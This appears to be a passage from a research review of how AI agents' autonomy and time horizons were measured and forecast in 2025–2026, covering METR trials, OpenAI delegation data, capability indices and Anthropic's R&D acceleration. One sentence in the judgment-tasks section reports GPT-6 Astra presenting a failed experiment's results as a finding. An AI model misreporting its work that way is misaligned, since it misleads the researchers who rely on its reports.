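Maintainers might have accepted more of the agents' patches if the agents could have revised them after a review, as human contributors normally do. The suite's tests also reject some valid fixes, so maintainers might accept a few of the patches that failed. Neither point changes the main result that maintainers would send back many of the patches that pass the tests.

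Such rejections could drastically shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing patches, regardless of task length, an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time. It would have no 80% time horizon, because its success rate would be below 80% even on the shortest tasks.

### Working time with and without AI

An agent's patch can also be acceptable without saving anyone time, because a person has to write the instructions, wait for the result and check it. METR tested whether AI saved developers time in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (Becker, Rush and colleagues,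 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

The best models of the time could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. But the developers knew their own code well, which probably matters a great deal. On METR's own software, maintainers fixed issues many times faster than contractors, so an agent can be much faster than a newcomer without helping the person who wrote the code.

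METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

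Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

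The tasks that developers held back could affect METR's estimates more than the tasks it measured. If developers had held back a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time those took, the 4% time saving among new developers would become 13%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds.

Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their recorded times difficult to interpret. Some said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The results suggest this too, but are very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

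A pilot in November 2026 avoided the refusals by letting everyone use AI on the same task. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

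This is good evidence that a stronger model helps people as well as raising scores. But the pilot compares two models, so it does not show how much either one saves compared with working without AI. The result is also a running time, which a program can measure, and the gain might be smaller on work that a person has to judge.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own researchers come closer to measuring autonomy, because they cover tasks that people wanted done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) cites a second OpenAI report, published in November, for the share of these tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

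| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates are less exact than benchmark scores. The human times are estimates, and no hidden tests check whether an agent has succeeded. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to judge, leaving it out makes the success rate too high.

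In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. A researcher willing to step in occasionally would therefore get more out of the agents than the table suggests.

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

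Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in ability. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work, and their success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Its September report describes some changes that could raise the success rate and others that could lower it. Between January and August, agents were used more often for monitoring, the kind of work at which they later did best. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which are probably harder. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this problem, but not the differences between kinds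 of work.

Delegation probably does not explain the whole rise. Within seven months, the success rate doubled in one time band and nearly tripled in the other, and models improved on many independent tests over the same period. How much of the rise came from better models is unknown.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be valuable to someone who can check its work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

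OpenAI's researchers were more critical in interviews, complaining of "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote at OpenAI, and their autonomy was mostly in carrying out research rather than choosing it.

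The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of Google's AI research from end to end. Agents were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' figures to estimate their agents' 80% horizons and compared these with the horizons that benchmark results would predict. The predictions come from converting models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR time horizons, not directly from METR's tests.

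By this method, the leading models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam's estimates for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the leading models' horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. With predictions matched to each company's own models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The scenario *AI 2027* gave ratios above 100 for both companies.

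Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. He blames the choice of test tasks, since a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and this excludes much of the messiness of ordinary work.

OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. The calculation below places each band at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and uses METR's formula to find the curve through both success rates.

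| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's estimate, and the 80% horizon barely grew, as he argues. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 4.3 months METR estimated for models since 2023. The same records can therefore show rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate required.

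The 50% horizons are more reliable than the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than any task in either band. The October 50% horizon falls inside one of the two bands, and the March one is not far below them. Because each month has only two data points, a small error in one success rate would also change the slope considerably.

### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists to his argument is that the capability index may be a poor basis for the comparison, and the index does seem to inflate the largest ratios. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about three times in five months. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, it had doubled only every 4.5 months.

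At that slower pace, the best 80% horizon in September would have been about 6.7 hours, a quarter of the converted figure but still about 33 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's direct measurement of Mythos Preview is about 15 times OpenAI's figure. The conversion therefore explains part of the difference, but a large gap remains without it.

Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask for an experiment that cannot work or leave out information the agent has no way to find. Benchmark builders try to remove such tasks. In a calculation using Claude Opus 4.6's figures (a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6), even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon.

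| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 h | 71 min |
| 5% | 10 h | 44 min |
| 10% | 8.3 h | 23 min |
| 15% | 6.6 h | 7 min |
| 20% | 5.1 h | None |

If about 17.5% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be about 33 times shorter, which would account for the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI's own models. The 50% horizon would fall by only about half. Impossible tasks could also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved while its 50% horizon more than doubled, because even better models cannot complete them.

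Nobody has shown that so many of the delegated tasks were impossible, and researchers have a reason to avoid giving agents hopeless work. But the calculation shows that an 80% horizon is an unreliable way to compare a cleaned-up benchmark with ordinary work. The same calculation applies to any failure that is equally common on short and long tasks, such as code that maintainers reject for its style. Unlike impossible tasks, those failures are real shortcomings of the agent.

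The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released the same kind of detail. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

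METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

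Anthropic may well be ahead. That would limit how far Naam's conclusion applies to the rest of the industry, but it would not explain why OpenAI's agents fall so far short of the horizons predicted for OpenAI's own models.

### Possible causes of the gap

The evidence is clearest for unwritten standards as a cause of the gap between passing tests and producing usable work. In METR's merge study, tests and maintainers judged the same patches, so differences in the model, the task or the agent's knowledge of the project cannot explain why a patch passed one and failed the other. The study does not show whether agents are unable to meet such standards or did not know them.

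There is also some direct evidence that missing context hurts performance. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions but left the work unchanged. The wide gap between maintainers and contractors on METR's software shows that people depend on context as well. In the developer trial, however, the effect of missing context is hard to separate from other possible causes, such as the time spent checking the AI's work.

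The models' weak results on METR's newer judgment tasks could be due to training on checkable tasks or to slow feedback during the work, and these explanations are hard to tell apart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Such work gives developers little to train on and also gives an agent little to learn from during the task.

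In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on only a quarter of the tasks involving code for running and serving models, even though a program can test much of that code. They did far better at spotting problems in training runs, which seems to need more judgment. The results therefore do not fit a simple division between checkable work and work that needs judgment. The code may depend on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that agents lacked, or researchers may have kept the easy parts for themselves, but the success rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

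## Longer tasks and judgment tasks in late 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models, and nearly all were tasks that a program could grade. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on public models' ability to do AI research. It introduced a new task set called TH2, a combined score called the METR Capability Index, and tasks that require judgment.

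### Tasks that take people a week

TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

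The two figures fit METR's earlier measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours around August. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra by October.

Estimated human times become more important as tasks get longer. If people needed only half as long for the new tasks as METR estimates, but the times for the older tasks were right, a 40-hour horizon would really be 20 hours, and the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 0.7 doublings instead of 1.7.

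### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

In one of METR's judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Presumably a design can reach the bar without being one that METR would use. Faisal reads "borderline" more strictly and concludes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

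These scores depend on what people at one organisation find useful, so they are less precise than a count of passed tests. But they are consistent with Epoch AI's own trial, in which GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment badly and presented the resulting failures as a finding.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task in September, taken from a dataset of arguments that already have ratings. Testers can compare a model's ratings with these, but they are a weaker standard than a software test, because if two careful people disagree about an argument, a model that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong.

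Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

METR had begun using such tasks before the November update. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including the set of rated arguments, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, and the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

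The second task is a constrained version of a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. They can change how they train the model, but not the goal or the hardware. According to The Decoder, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and mid-2026, in 82 documented steps. The average step made training about 4% faster.

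A contest like this has no natural pass mark, and its tasks have no fixed length, so a time horizon does not suit it well. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon" instead. Testers estimate how much improvement people and agents each achieve at different budgets, counting labour, tokens and the computing power used for experiments. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

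To estimate the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave a very rough estimate of $2,500 for a further 1% improvement. At that rate, an average step in the contest would cost about $11,000, though the earlier steps were probably easier and cheaper.

METR (2026) judged the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's strong results on the budget version of the speedrun. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR wrote both evaluations under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

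### How a capability index works

A capability index combines results from many task suites, so it can compare models that have no tests in common. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 59 benchmarks and publishes for 264 models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

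1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the published scores together. This works because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks. If one group of models was tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, then B links A to C.

The table shows predicted scores for two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1, that have difficulties of 150 and 170.

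| Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 95% | 73% |

A rise in the index from 170 to 180 adds only 7 percentage points on the easier benchmark, which is nearly saturated, but 23 on the harder one. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks stop separating the best models, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

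The size of an index point is arbitrary, since multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten would leave all the predictions unchanged. A point does not represent a percentage of tasks or an amount of human time. A rise of ten points could make little difference to an agent's usefulness at one level of the scale and let the agent take over a whole kind of work at another.

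The ECI includes agent suites such as MirrorCode, but also chess puzzles, school mathematics and factual questions, so it does not measure agents alone. It still includes SWE-bench Verified, whose answers several models had partly memorised. Its scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

Epoch AI had already found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the results were best fit by separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast, though several other accelerating curves fit almost as well.

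The main evidence for a further speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's estimate covers only improvement on well-defined tasks, but news reports simplified the finding. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

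Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public case depends largely on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period falls mostly after the 2024 speed-up, so any doubling would be in addition to that speed-up.

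Readers of METR's graph disagree about its shape. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

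These explanations are hard to tell apart. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and 1.63 times the old rate would be about 25. After a year, the two forecasts would differ by only 4 points, which is less than the width of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro on the similar ECI scale. Either rate would mean that Anthropic had sped up considerably.

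The estimate is more sensitive to which models and benchmarks it includes. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with or overtaking its rivals.

METR's time horizons for public models do not show that the pace of growth doubled. The longest horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.1 months. If the pace had then doubled, the horizon would have reached several hundred hours by autumn 2026, but METR's update estimated the best models' horizon at about a working week.

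This check is rough because METR changed its tasks and GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI, not Anthropic. Public results also leave out unreleased models, which matter most to METR's finding. But the check makes it less likely that progress doubled across the whole industry.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up, so it mattered to the company whether the speed-up was slightly more or less than that. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speed-up to AI.

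In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

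METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. The public evidence cannot settle the question because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

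### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without that assistance.

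Another possible cause is that progress became easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which may have produced more improvement for the same research effort. Davidson still accepts that AI's contribution to research has grown quickly.

Cotra argues that, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. The argument has three steps:

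1. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. Without faster growth in experimental compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
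3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold from internal models, which seems to support the estimate, but people are poor judges of such speed-ups. METR found in 2025 that developers thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps imply algorithms are improving 1.8 times as fast and researchers are working 3.2 times as fast, about a third of the ninefold figure.

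## How forecasts of agent scores turned out

Since late 2024, forecasters have published dated, numerical predictions of agents' scores. Some of their predictions for 2025 were too high and others were too low. For 2026, most early forecasts of METR's time horizons were too low, and a straight-line extrapolation of the fast progress since 2024 was more accurate than most people's forecasts.

### Benchmark scores for 2025

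Around the end of 2024, the newsletter publisher AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group probably leaned towards expecting fast progress.

Four of the questions were about the agent benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, RE-Bench and Cybench. Cybench is a suite of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench scores are averaged over tasks, on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

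The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters expected companies to train heavily for the benchmark and push scores close to saturation. Scores took longer to reach that level, perhaps because 16% of the problems had serious flaws, which OpenAI found later.

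On Cybench, some forecasters did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought companies would hesitate to publish a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish one. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it was tested on.

The RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than it looks. The outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. A small market on the same question at Manifold, a prediction site that mostly uses play money, also had a median of about 1.1. But traders in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* gave only a 19% chance to a score between 1.0 and 1.2, where the result fell.

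The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. The best scores that summer were 74.5% and about 61%. The same team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) called progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. The score had risen 2.5 points from the team's starting point of 72%, instead of the forecast 13.

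That starting point may have been too high. A comment on tdko's posts put the best score when they were published at about 64%, which would mean that scores rose about 10 points instead of the expected 21. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's early score of 71.7% was the best of five attempts. AI Digest's survey did not count such scores, because a programmer fixing a real bug cannot use the hidden tests to pick the right attempt.

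By its own team's estimate, the world was moving at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. That figure averages several categories, including revenue and computing power, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the agent forecasts alone. Giving all 15 predictions equal weight raises it to 75%.

The accuracy of their time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error. tdko read that line as reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest 50% horizon, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes on TH1.1.

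| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
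| *AI 2027* | OSWorld, mid-2025 | 65% | 60.8% | Slightly too high |
| *AI 2027*, published graph | 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 h | 42 min | Too high |

The survey figures are medians. Three members of the AI Futures Project took part in the survey and placed 10th, 16th and 41st overall out of 413. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they beat most other participants on Cybench, but that each expected too much progress on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

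### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra came third in the same survey, despite overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark. On 14 January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

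Cotra based the forecast on past growth. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that pace, the longest horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra predicted 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Another forecast in the same post stayed closer to the trend. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169.

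By 5 March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would bring the horizon to 24 hours, and horizons had recently been doubling much faster than that. Agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

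The measurement also changed Cotra's view of a more extreme outcome, the full automation of AI research in 2026. In January, Cotra had given this a 10% chance, which several other forecasters thought a bit high. In March, 10% seemed about right to Cotra again. According to the post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra still thought full automation was more likely to come in the next three to five years than in 2026, but no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out for that year.

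Faisal reported that METR's November update put the horizon of the best public models at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and the result lies at the upper end of the January range. The March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. A newer model could still change this before the year ends, but so far the January forecast is closer than the March revision, which Cotra made after a single, very imprecise measurement.

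Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, and reviewed them in August with help from two AI models. For each of five kinds of work, Cotra had given AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Claude Opus 4.7 had already finished the video game Pokémon Red, and several AI systems had solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and agents were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

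In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of the forecast, while organising events was roughly on schedule. Cotra pointed out that tasks which are easy to specify for a forecast also tend to be easier for AI.

### Other forecasts of time horizons

In a small, informal poll in late 2025, METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Interpolating between these answers gives a median of about 22 hours. The longest horizon measured at the time of the poll was 2 hours 42 minutes.

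Prediction markets were no more optimistic. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), traders gave about a 15% chance that any model released by the end of August would have a time horizon of 16 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April 2026. In February 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the median forecast for the year's longest time horizon in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* was just over 20 hours, with a 14% chance of more than 40 hours.

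At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt now expected horizons to double every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

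Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a doubling every 170 days would have led to a horizon of between 11 and 18 hours by September 2026, depending on whether METR's TH1 or TH1.1 figure is used for GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI that month, reached about 40 hours. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, slightly higher than the estimate before the first revision.

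The August 2025 post also gave a roughly 25% chance that agents would have an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. To reach a working month of 167 hours by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double about 5.8 times in 21 months, or once every 3.6 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for 50% horizons is also 3.6 months, so the outcome now looks more likely than it did in August 2025.

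Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and members of the public to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two.

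The experts may have assumed that growth would slow to its long-run pace, a doubling every seven months. At that pace, the April record of 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.5 hours in December, compared with 5.8 hours at the 131-day doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even at the seven-month pace, the April record would grow to eight hours by autumn 2027.

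One forecast used other test scores instead of dates. On 7 April, before METR had published a result for Mythos, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that its time horizon would be about 16 hours, based on the relationship between earlier models' combined benchmark scores and their time horizons. METR's later result of at least 16 hours fits this prediction, but it was too imprecise to show whether the prediction was accurate or much too low.

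AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with a question on the doubling time of METR's horizons. The forecasts have no final score yet because the answer depends on the models available on 31 December. In March, the matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had a median between 3.5 and 4 months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months falls in that range. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also shortened two *AI 2027* authors' median estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

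| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Median (20th to 80th percentile) | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | About 22 h | About 40 h | Too low |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 50% horizon, models released by August 2026 | About 9 h (6 to 15 h) | At least 16 h | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 h (15 to 40 h) | About 40 h | Too low |
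| Manifold, February 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | About 20 h (14 to 35 h) | About 40 h | Too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 h | About 40 h | Too high so far |
| Donahue, April 2026 | 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | At least 16 h | None detectable |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 h | 3.1 h by May | Not settled |
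| Manifold, March 2026 | Doubling time in 2026 | 3.5 to 4 months | 3.6 months in November | None so far |

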